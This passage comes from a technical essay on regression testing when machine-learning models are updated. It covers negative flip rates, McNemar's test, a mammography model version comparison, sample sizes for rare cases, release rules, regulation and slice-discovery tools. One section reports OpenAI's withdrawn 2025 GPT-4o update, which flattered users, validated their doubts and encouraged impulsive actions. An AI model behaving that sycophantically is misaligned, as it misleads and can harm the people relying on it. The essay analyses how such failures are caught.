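| Newly right | 300 | 5 | 305 |
| Newly wrong | 102 | 35 | 137 |

The accuracy gain equals the number of newly right cases minus the number of newly wrong ones. Here that is 305 − 137 = 168, or 1.7% of all cases. The same gain could come from 168 corrections and no new errors, or from 1,168 corrections and 1,000 new errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 1-point gain from a model that corrects 6% of cases and introduces errors in 5%.

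The negative flip rate is the number of newly wrong cases divided by all cases. Here it is 1.4%. Some papers, such as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), divide by only the cases that the old model got right. The overall rate is then 1.5%, which is almost the same, but on the rare cases the rate is 35% by the first definition and 44% by the second.

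### McNemar's test

If two models are equally accurate, newly right and newly wrong cases should be about equally common. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to put down to chance. It uses only the cases that changed, because the others don't favour either model. With b newly right cases and c newly wrong ones, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When few cases have changed, testers use an exact version, which calculates how often b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly.

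In the example, the statistic for all cases is 168² / 442 = 64, which is very strong evidence that the new model is more accurate overall. For the rare cases alone, it is 30² / 40 = 22.5, which is strong evidence that the new model is worse on them. A paired test on the whole test set can therefore miss worse results on rare cases, just as average accuracy can, unless testers also run it on those cases separately.

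The exact two-sided test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level when five or fewer rare cases change. Even if five change and all of them get worse, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

### Two versions of one mammography model

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial system that gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Both versions scored 117,709 examinations done in the Norwegian screening programme between 2009 and 2018. Radiologists had found cancer in 737 of these examinations, and another 200 preceded an interval cancer.

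For screen-detected cancers, AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976, and the share with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share with the top score stayed flat, at 90 of 200 with the old version and 89 with the new one. Individual scores changed a good deal:

| | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Top score from both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Top score from neither version | 37 | 87 |
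| Moved up to the top score | 58 | 23 |
| Moved down from the top score | 11 | 24 |
| McNemar's statistic | 32.0 | 0.02 |

The new version did better on average but not on the rare cases, and the overall figures don't show this. With both kinds of cancer counted as positives, AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Because that figure is a weighted average of the AUCs for the two kinds, we can work out the AUC for interval cancers alone, which was about 0.76 with the old version and 0.75 with the new one. All of the improvement came from cancers that radiologists had already found without the software.

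The same thing happened at the low end of the scale. With both versions, 99.9% of examinations scored 1 to 7 (low risk) had no cancer. But screen-detected cancers in this group fell from 32 to 10, while interval cancers rose from 61 to 67. That would matter to a programme whose radiologists gave low-risk mammograms less attention.

Equal totals don't prove that the two versions are equally good on interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of these cancers given the top score runs from a drop of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 6. Among screen-detected cancers the share rose by 6.4 points, but the difference between the changes in the two groups falls just short of statistical significance. Some interval cancers may also have left no visible sign on the mammogram, in which case no update could find them.

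Of the 11 screen-detected cancers that lost the top score, ten were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, the most aggressive grade. Among all invasive screen-detected cancers with a recorded grade, about 24% were grade 3. However, six out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 26% to 88%. Larsen and colleagues also compared tumour size, spread to lymph nodes, subtype and appearance, and one odd result is unsurprising among so many comparisons.

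The ten cases also leave out cancers that moved the other way, including nine grade 3 screen-detected cancers that gained the top score. When interval cancers are included, 17 grade 3 cancers moved up and 16 moved down, compared with 27 up and 6 down for grade 1. The update doesn't seem to have made the system worse at detecting aggressive cancers, but nearly all of the net gain was in less aggressive ones.

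After the update, Transpara gave 10.7% of examinations the top score, up from 10.1%. Among women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be free of cancer, the share with the top score rose from 25.2% to 31.4%. Giving the top score more often may explain part of the gain in screen-detected cancers, but not the higher AUC. The study used old scans, so we don't know how radiologists would have acted on the new scores, and all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines. The MASAI trial used version 1.7, so its results on interval cancers don't automatically apply to the update.

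### How often updates break correct answers

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers, which is the share of test images that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a negative flip rate of about 3%.

A year later, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same in language tasks. Replacing the language model BERT with a larger version raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of the cases, about eight times the gain, went from right to wrong.

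They also found that new errors can cluster in one ability. They built test sets for a model that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each set had 500 sentence pairs and tested one feature of language. The old model made almost no errors on the set that switched sentences between active and passive voice. The larger model got 95.5% of the pairs wrong that the old model had got right, as a share of the whole set and averaged over five training runs. A low flip rate on an ordinary test set could therefore hide the near-total loss of an ability that the set rarely tests.

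The highest published rates of negative flips, more than 60% in some language-model updates, come from summarising dialogues, where *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) counted any drop in a summary's word overlap with a reference summary as a flip. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the paper's rates were about 2% to 12%. For example, when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a sentence-completion test, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong.

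Flips still occur in current models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. Reverting to the older model after a successful upgrade can turn more correct answers into wrong ones than the upgrade did.

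### Training a new model to keep old answers right

One way to reduce flips is ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained models. Each model makes some errors that the others don't, and averaging removes many of them, so two ensembles disagree less than two single models.

Distillation trains the new model partly to imitate the old one. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues gave more weight to examples that the old model got right. Their loss is

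ordinary loss + Σ (α + β × r) × distance between the two models' outputs,

where r is 1 if the old model got the training example right and 0 if it didn't. With α = 1 and β = 5, imitation counts six times as much on the examples that the old model got right. They call this focal distillation, and tested it by training the same small network twice on ImageNet:

| | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate | Parameters |
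|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 12 million |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% | 187 million |

The ensembles had the fewest errors and flips but took about 16 times as much computation to run. They also required replacing the old model with an ensemble, so they don't help a developer whose old model is already in use. Focal distillation takes no extra computation to run but makes the new model slightly less accurate. It is also sensitive to its settings. With β = 20, the error rate rose to 33.6% and the benefit disappeared.

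Echterhoff and colleagues trained a compatibility adapter, a small add-on to a language model. It was trained to imitate the new model wherever its own prediction was correct and the old model everywhere else. The adapter cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. It helped less when the versions differed greatly. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it removed 18% of the flips in summarising dialogues but at most about 5% on tasks with right and wrong answers, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 30.0% to 27.0%. An adapter could also pass on the old model's biases.

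Adding new categories to a classifier is especially likely to cause errors on cases it used to get right, because the new categories compete with the old ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) give the new categories a bonus during training, which makes the network learn to recognise the old categories by a wider margin. They remove the bonus afterwards. When they expanded a classifier from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet categories, negative flips fell from 9.2% to about 6%. One version of the method did this without raising the overall error rate. Developers have to train an additional reference model and tune the bonus for each dataset.

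Other methods keep the old model running. For tasks such as analysing a sentence's grammar, Cai and colleagues used the new model to generate several answers and the old model to select one. This reduced flips more than distillation or ensembling in every update they tried. Sheng and Lu propose sending risky cases back to the old model, but they found no warning sign that worked for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, the difference between the two models' probabilities was more often the better guide.

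Developers can also limit flips directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions and sets the threshold for declining based on how many previously correct answers the model would lose.

Most of this work counts flips on ordinary test cases, so it provides little evidence about rare, high-consequence ones. Common cases dominate distillation too, because it averages over training examples. Xie and colleagues suggested applying distillation to high-stakes examples supplied by the user, but this was the only option on their list that they didn't test.

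### Flips that happen by chance

Retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes its starting parameters, is enough to cause flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their seed. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images, so about 5.2% would be negative flips if one copy replaced the other. Xie and colleagues found that changing only the seed made 2.3% to 4.2% of the answers newly wrong in four language tasks.

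A flip rate of 4% may therefore have nothing to do with the new model's design. To check, developers can retrain the old model with several random seeds and measure how often one copy gets a case wrong that another gets right. An error caused by chance is just as bad for the users it affects, but blaming the new design would lead developers to fix the wrong thing.

Language models add another source of chance, because they usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose two versions each have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. If testers run each version once, about 9% of the answers will be newly right and 9% newly wrong, even though the versions are equally accurate. McNemar's test accounts for this, because random flips should be about equally common in both directions. But a list of newly wrong cases will include many that the new version is no more likely to get wrong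 than the old one.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing a single run of each model, in which the model always chose the most probable word, missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were within the random variation between runs. In a second pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the number of questions on which the newer model did worse was no higher than chance could produce.

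Xu and Wu's tests of OpenAI's models also suggest that comparing single answers is an unreliable way to find losses. They picked one answer at random from each model's 50 attempts at a question. Across all the upgrades and tests, they found 175 cases where the old model's answer was right and the new model's was wrong. Only 87 of these were on questions where the full set of attempts showed a reliable loss, and eight were on questions where the new model was reliably better. The single answers also missed more than half of the 202 reliable losses.

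The scoring rule can create flips too. The score on following instructions fell by 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when Xu and Wu required the exact format, but by only 0.04 points when they allowed small formatting differences. This update could break a program that reads the model's output, even though a person might not notice any change.

### Severity and suites of past failures

The negative flip rate counts every newly wrong case equally. A new model that newly mislabels 20 holiday photographs has a higher rate than one that newly misses 10 tumours. Testers can instead weight each flip by the harm or benefit it brings, if they can agree on the weights.

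Many developers also keep a fixed suite of cases that earlier versions got wrong or that matter too much to get wrong again, and every new version has to pass it before release. The suite can give a rare case far more influence than its frequency would, and it is easy to rerun. But it contains only failures that somebody has already noticed. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, the model may also learn those particular cases without getting better at similar ones.

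The way developers choose the cases can also distort the comparison. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, and its developers put the 100 or so that it got wrong into a suite. Running the same model again would appear to fix about half of them. In Cacioli's data for Llama, 163 of the 454 questions that the old version rarely got right improved reliably, and none got worse. Of the 187 that it nearly always got right, 105 got worse and none improved. Part of this is inevitable, because a score near zero can hardly fall and a score near 100% can hardly rise. A suite made up of the old model's failures therefore makes the new model look better than it is, while a suite made up of the old model's successes can show only losses. The mammography comparison avoids this bias because it grouped cancers by radiologists' findings and later diagnoses, not by either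 version's scores.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even rare harmful answers could reach many people.

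The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings favoured more agreeable answers.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, programming, chat quality and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to launch the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' doubts.

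The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours, and it later called the launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI published no count of harmful answers before and after the update, so we don't know how much worse the model became, if at all, on rare, high-consequence cases. A paired comparison could have helped measure this, for example by giving both versions the same messages from people in distress or about to make a rash decision. But it would have worked only if the testers had scored the answers for sycophancy. If they had scored them by users' approval, some answers that flattered people into bad decisions would have counted as improvements.

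Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which guard against a repeat of this failure but not other kinds. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. This will sometimes delay a good update because of a mistaken hunch, but when a product has hundreds of millions of users, a short delay to investigate usually does less harm than releasing a bad update.

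## Testing groups named in advance

OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy, although its staff knew of the risk. Developers can avoid such gaps by deciding, before they test a new model, which groups of rare cases matter and the largest drop in performance they would accept on each. They also collect enough examples from each group to detect a drop of that size. If they can't rule out a larger drop in any group, they don't release the model.

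*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends defining the groups before validation and basing them on the decision at stake, not on the data. A breast-screening programme might name grade 3 cancers and each make of mammography machine as groups. A developer who looks at the results first can easily choose groups where the model happened to do well.

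### How many rare cases a test needs

If a model has no failures on n randomly chosen rare cases, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no failures, and the bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 30 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

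Comparing two models takes more cases. If the old model's sensitivity is p₁, the new model's is p₂, and testers run each on a separate sample, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

rare cases. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The last column shows how many random cases contain that many rare ones if one case in 200 is rare:

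| Fall in sensitivity | Rare cases per model | Random cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 | about 40,000 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 | about 136,000 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 | about 770,000 |

Testing both models on the same cases, called a paired test, usually reduces the number of cases needed. If the new model gets 11% of the rare cases newly wrong and 1% newly right, about 90 cases are enough to detect the 10-point fall in accuracy. If the two models' errors are unrelated, pairing hardly reduces the number of cases. A paired test can also reduce labelling when testers can recognise a group without knowing the right answers, as with posts in Arabic, because they only need to label the posts on which the models disagree.

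Medical test sets are often much too small. *KAISEN* (2026) simulated audits that looked for a 5-point gap in sensitivity between two groups of patients. With 500 patients in each group, an audit had a 9% chance of finding the gap, and with 8,000 it had a 73% chance. Audits need so many patients partly because only those who have the condition count towards sensitivity. None of the 78 groups in the paper's own benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In pathology, Homeyer and colleagues found that studies typically used thousands of slides but only hundreds of patients, so at most a handful of those patients would have a disease variant that affects 1% of patients.

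Some textbook formulas also become unreliable in small groups. The usual confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After 30 cases with no failures, this interval runs from 0% to 0%, whereas the rule of three allows a failure rate of almost 10%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and that p-values based on large-sample formulas are unreliable in very small groups. Exact methods avoid the problem, but they can't make up for having too few cases.

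### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If a developer releases every model that isn't shown to be worse, collecting fewer rare cases makes it easier for a bad model to pass.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes three release rules. Suppose the largest acceptable loss is 5 points and the standard error of the measured change is 10 points, roughly what 30 rare cases per model would give. The developer could release the new model if

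- the measured loss is at most 5 points (point estimate);
- the results don't show, with 95% confidence, that the loss is more than 5 points (no detected harm); or
- the results do show, with 95% confidence, that the loss is at most 5 points (non-inferiority).

The paper calculates the chance of release under the last two rules when the new model is really 20 points worse. The same formula gives the other figures in this table:

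| Chance of release | New model 20 points worse | New model equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 6.7% | 69% |
| No detected harm | 55.8% | 98% |
| Non-inferiority | 0.08% | 13% |

Under the "no detected harm" rule, a developer would release the much worse model more than half the time. The non-inferiority rule, which the MASAI trial used for interval cancers, almost always prevents that release, but with so few cases it also blocks 87% of harmless updates.

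Collecting more rare cases solves this. If both models have a sensitivity of p, each needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

rare cases to give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing. At 90% sensitivity and a margin of 5 points, that is about 445 cases per model. A margin of 10 points needs only about 111, but it means accepting that the new model might miss up to twice as many of the dangerous cases. Developers should choose the margin by asking how much harm the extra misses would do, and they should choose it before they see any results. Otherwise it's tempting to pick whichever margin the new model can meet.

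Small permitted losses can add up. If five successive updates each lower sensitivity by 4 points, each one is within a 5-point limit, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. To prevent this, developers can compare every new version with both the previous version and a fixed reference version.

Researchers have begun to turn these ideas into release procedures. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, proposes an "acceptance gate" to block false improvements in model updates. If a new model fails in only one group, the developer may be able to keep the old model for that group and use the new one elsewhere. This requires software to identify the group beforehand, which it can do for scans from a particular machine but not for subtle hip fractures, because recognising those is the model's task.

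### Test sets with extra rare cases

Few developers can afford to label 40,000 random cases to find 200 rare ones. They can instead build an enriched test set, in which rare cases are much more common than in real life, and then reweight the results to estimate performance in the population.

Suppose an enriched set contains 400 scans with cancer and 1,000 without, while in the population one scan in 200 shows cancer. The model catches 360 of the cancers (90%) and correctly clears 950 of the healthy scans (95%):

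| | In the enriched set | Reweighted to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 88% | 8% |

The reweighted accuracy is 0.005 × 90% + 0.995 × 95%, or about 95%. Reweighting changes precision far more than accuracy, because healthy scans are much more common in the population and produce most of its alarms. Without reweighting, a hospital would expect nearly nine in ten alarms to be right, when fewer than one in ten would be.

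Reweighting corrects for how many rare cases are in the set, but not for where they came from. If the cancers come from a specialist hospital and the healthy scans from an ordinary clinic, a model may learn to tell the two places apart. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, warns of this in draft guidance on AI devices. Its examples are a dataset in which the same instrument took all the images of diseased patients, and photographs of melanoma that include a ruler. Homeyer and colleagues advise against filling gaps in a test set with synthetic images, because the methods for generating them rely on simplified models of how real images vary.

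An enriched set also needs harmless cases that resemble the dangerous ones. A set of only real emergencies would favour a model that always raises the alarm, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

Curated challenge sets such as HateCheck, in which people write or select every case, can reveal a weakness but can't show how often a model fails in use. The rule of three doesn't apply to them because their cases are not a random sample. A model that correctly classifies 100 threats written for the test may still miss 3% or more of real threats.

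A test set becomes less informative when developers use it repeatedly, since they tend to keep the versions that happened to do well on it. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using a test set only once, on a finished model. Ideally, they argue, an independent body should run the test and the cases should remain unpublished. Using each test set only once makes frequent updates difficult, because each new version would need several hundred new rare cases.

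### Scores based on the worst results

Testers sometimes summarise results for many groups with a single number, such as worst-group accuracy. That number can be very unstable. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four language models sort 253 answers that Japanese companies had given to investors' questions into five classes, from strong refusal to strong commitment. Only two of the answers were strong refusals, so a single answer changed a model's accuracy on that class by 50 percentage points.

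The standard error of worst-class accuracy was 35 points, larger than the 30-point gap between the best and worst models. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on worst-class accuracy but third on the measures that Chang and colleagues considered reliable. They excluded from their main ranking any measure that depended on a class with fewer than 50 examples. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how well the models recognise strong refusals, and testers who care about refusals need to find more examples of them.

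The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and testers have 50 cases from each. The lowest group score will be about 81% on average, just by chance. Dividing the same test set into more groups lowers this figure further, even though the model hasn't changed.

One way to make the scores of small groups less noisy is to pull each one towards the overall average. *SureMap* (2024) notes that even giving every group the overall average can work well when data are scarce. This estimate is biased but much less noisy than separate estimates for each group.

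Adjusting a small group's error rate toward the overall rate is risky for rare, high-consequence cases. Suppose a group has 8 errors in 20 cases, the overall error rate is 10%, and true error rates typically differ between groups by about 5 points. The adjustment lowers the group's estimated error rate from 40% to about 21%. That is a reasonable guess for an ordinary group, but developers name a rare case in advance because they suspect it is not ordinary. They should at least see the unadjusted rate next to the adjusted one.

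Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, needs no named groups. It is the average loss over the worst share of cases, often the worst 5%:

CVaR = E[L | L ≥ q],

where L is the loss on a case and q is the level that only the worst 5% of cases reach. Suppose one model does harm of 1 in each of 100 cases, while another does harm of 0.5 in 95 cases and 10.5 in the other five. Both have a mean of 1, but the first has a CVaR of 1 and the second a CVaR of 10.5.

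CVaR is useful only if the loss reflects how serious each error is. If every error counts as 1, a model that gets more than 5% of cases wrong has a CVaR of 1 however serious its errors are, because its worst 5% of cases are all errors. The worst 5% can also be different cases for each model, so a better CVaR doesn't mean the new model does better on the cases the old one handled worst.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of which were also among those tested, rated the harm in each answer. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average harm can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their detailed results don't support this. These are the two pairs they single out:

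| | Mean harm | CVaR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) |

Mean harm and CVaR rank all 11 models in the same order except for the first pair, which swap places and have overlapping intervals. In the second pair, gpt-oss-120b is ahead on both measures and the confidence interval for the difference in CVaR includes zero, although Abhishek and colleagues present this pair as an example of a decision that tail risk would reverse. Average harm was therefore a good guide to the worst answers in this test. CVaR could still reveal a difference between other models, but the difference would have to be large, because 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45.

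### Many groups and overlapping groups

The more groups a developer tests, the more false alarms they should expect. If a new model is no worse in any of 20 separate groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Statisticians correct for this in two main ways. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the average share of findings that are false. Chang and colleagues ran 90 comparisons between pairs of models under different instructions and settings. Without correction, 41 were significant at the 5% level. Seventeen remained significant with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Holm.

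Correcting for multiple comparisons can make releases less safe. If a model passes whenever tests detect no harm, a stricter standard of proof makes harm harder to detect, so a bad model is more likely to pass. The standard gets stricter with each group the developer adds to the list, which weakens the check on every group.

The non-inferiority rule doesn't have this problem and needs no correction, as long as the new model must pass in every group. A model that is unacceptably worse in one group still has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But harmless updates are more likely to fail when there are more groups. A harmless update with an 80% chance of passing in any one group has only about a 1% chance of passing in all 20. Raising its chance of passing in all 20 to 80% would take about 1,100 rare cases per model in every group, instead of 445. This is a strong reason to keep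 the list short and limit it to groups where a loss would do serious harm.

Groups also overlap. An older woman scanned on a new machine belongs to at least three, so a single fault can make the model fail the tests for several of them.

A fault can also affect only the people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 Black patients in a test set have no insurance, and the error rate among those 30 rises from 10% to 50%. The error rate for Black patients overall then rises by only 1.2 points. Testing every combination of groups could reveal such faults, but there are many combinations and most contain few people. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* reports that statistical power fell sharply as groups became more specific.

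*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) replaces the many separate tests with a single test of the claim that the model reaches a required standard in every group above a minimum size. Auditors can choose each new case in light of earlier results without invalidating the test, and they can reject the claim without working out which group is worst. But the test starts from the assumption that the model meets the standard in all these groups, so a short audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The test also leaves out any group below the minimum size, which may include the rarest dangerous cases.

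### What regulators ask for

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA warns that when a manufacturer evaluates only the whole population, acceptable results in some subgroups can hide worse results in others. The agency asks manufacturers to set success criteria before the study, plan for multiple tests, and report performance with confidence intervals. The subgroups should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, features of the disease, clinical site and equipment.

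Under the draft, a subgroup needs enough patients for adequate statistical power only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A company that makes no claim about grade 3 cancers could therefore report results from only a few dozen cases, and the confidence interval would be too wide to rule out a serious loss of accuracy.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. It is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

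Most of these recommendations would reveal a performance gap within one device. The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, issued in August 2025, is more relevant to tail regressions. A manufacturer uses such a plan to describe future updates and the criteria they must meet, and can then make those updates without new submissions. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that an update that misses the criteria does need a new submission. A plan that includes a maximum loss for each named group comes close to the design described here. However, the guidance is nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

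The European Union's rules are more general. Its 2021 proposal for an AI Act classed AI used in laboratory diagnosis as high-risk. Homeyer and colleagues report that the proposal required test data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The version the EU adopted in 2024 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Providers of high-risk systems must also tell users, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The Act doesn't set a maximum loss for any group or a minimum number of rare cases.

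The US may loosen its pre-release requirements for devices based on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before and after release. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal common failures quickly, but it takes longer to reveal rare ones. If one patient in 200 is a rare case, a device has to be used on about 40,000 patients to cover 200 rare cases.

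## Finding failing groups that nobody has named

A list of named groups leaves out any group that nobody has thought of. Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, searches the test results for groups of similar cases on which the model makes many errors.

Most of these tools turn each test case into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar numbers. They group the cases into clusters, using both the vectors and the model's errors, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. A person then looks at the worst clusters and tries to name what the cases in each one have in common. The 2019 work on chest drains included an early version of this method, which worked for collapsed lungs but not for bone X-rays.

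### How Domino finds a group

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that later researchers often use as a reference point. The tool represents photographs as vectors using CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP gives similar vectors to an image and a phrase that describes it. For chest X-rays, Domino uses networks trained in a similar way on scans and radiologists' reports.

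Domino then assumes that every case comes from one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has its own typical vectors, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of model predictions. The program looks for the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising

Σ over cases: log Σ over clusters j: P(j) × P(vector | j) × [P(label | j) × P(prediction | j)]^γ.

The setting γ controls how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the vectors. If γ is too low, the clusters contain similar images but not unusually many errors. If it is too high, the clusters contain errors that have nothing in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10.

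Domino ranks the clusters by the gap between their labels and the model's predictions. A cluster ranks high if, for example, 80% of its images show a bird but the model predicts a bird in only 30%. False alarms and misses in the same cluster could cancel out, so Domino starts each cluster from cases with mostly one kind of result, such as misses.

Domino also suggests a name for each cluster. It takes the cluster's average vector, subtracts the average vector for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches what is left. For a cluster of birds photographed indoors, subtracting the average bird vector might leave something close to the vector for "indoors".

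### Tests on failures planted by researchers

Researchers can only tell whether a tool has found the right group if they already know which group is failing. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a trained model that was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on a group they had labelled. Their tool, Domino, found the group in 36% of the tests, 12 points more than earlier tools. On photographs, the first name it suggested for a rare group was exactly right or a synonym 35% of the time. Tools generally did worse on rare groups than on groups affected by shortcuts or wrong labels.

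Their main score, precision-at-10, takes the ten cases that fit a cluster best and counts how many belong to the failing group. A tool can therefore get a perfect score by finding ten members of a group of 500. *CB-SLICE* (2026) still uses this score and includes Domino among the tools for comparison.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, set a stricter test. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained models to fail on one to three groups of them. A tool had to return clusters that lay at least 80% inside a failing group and together covered at least 80% of it. They then repeated the test on real photographs, with both requirements lowered to 50%. PlaneSpot is their own tool:

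| Share of failing groups found | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

All four tools did worse on photographs despite the easier standard. They also found a smaller share of the failing groups when a model had several, often because they merged two groups into one cluster. Most had more trouble with narrowly defined groups, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for rare cases.

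Plumb and colleagues planted the failures by training on wrong labels. Natural failures may be easier or harder to find. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that most benchmarks for these tools use whole-image classification, often with simplified shortcuts like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the tools can find failures in tasks such as locating each pedestrian in a street scene.

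### People often misread the clusters

A cluster of images is of little use until someone describes it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 sets of photographs that Domino or PlaneSpot had picked out because a model had trouble with them. For comparison, the researchers also showed random samples of the model's errors. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses about where the model failed. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them.

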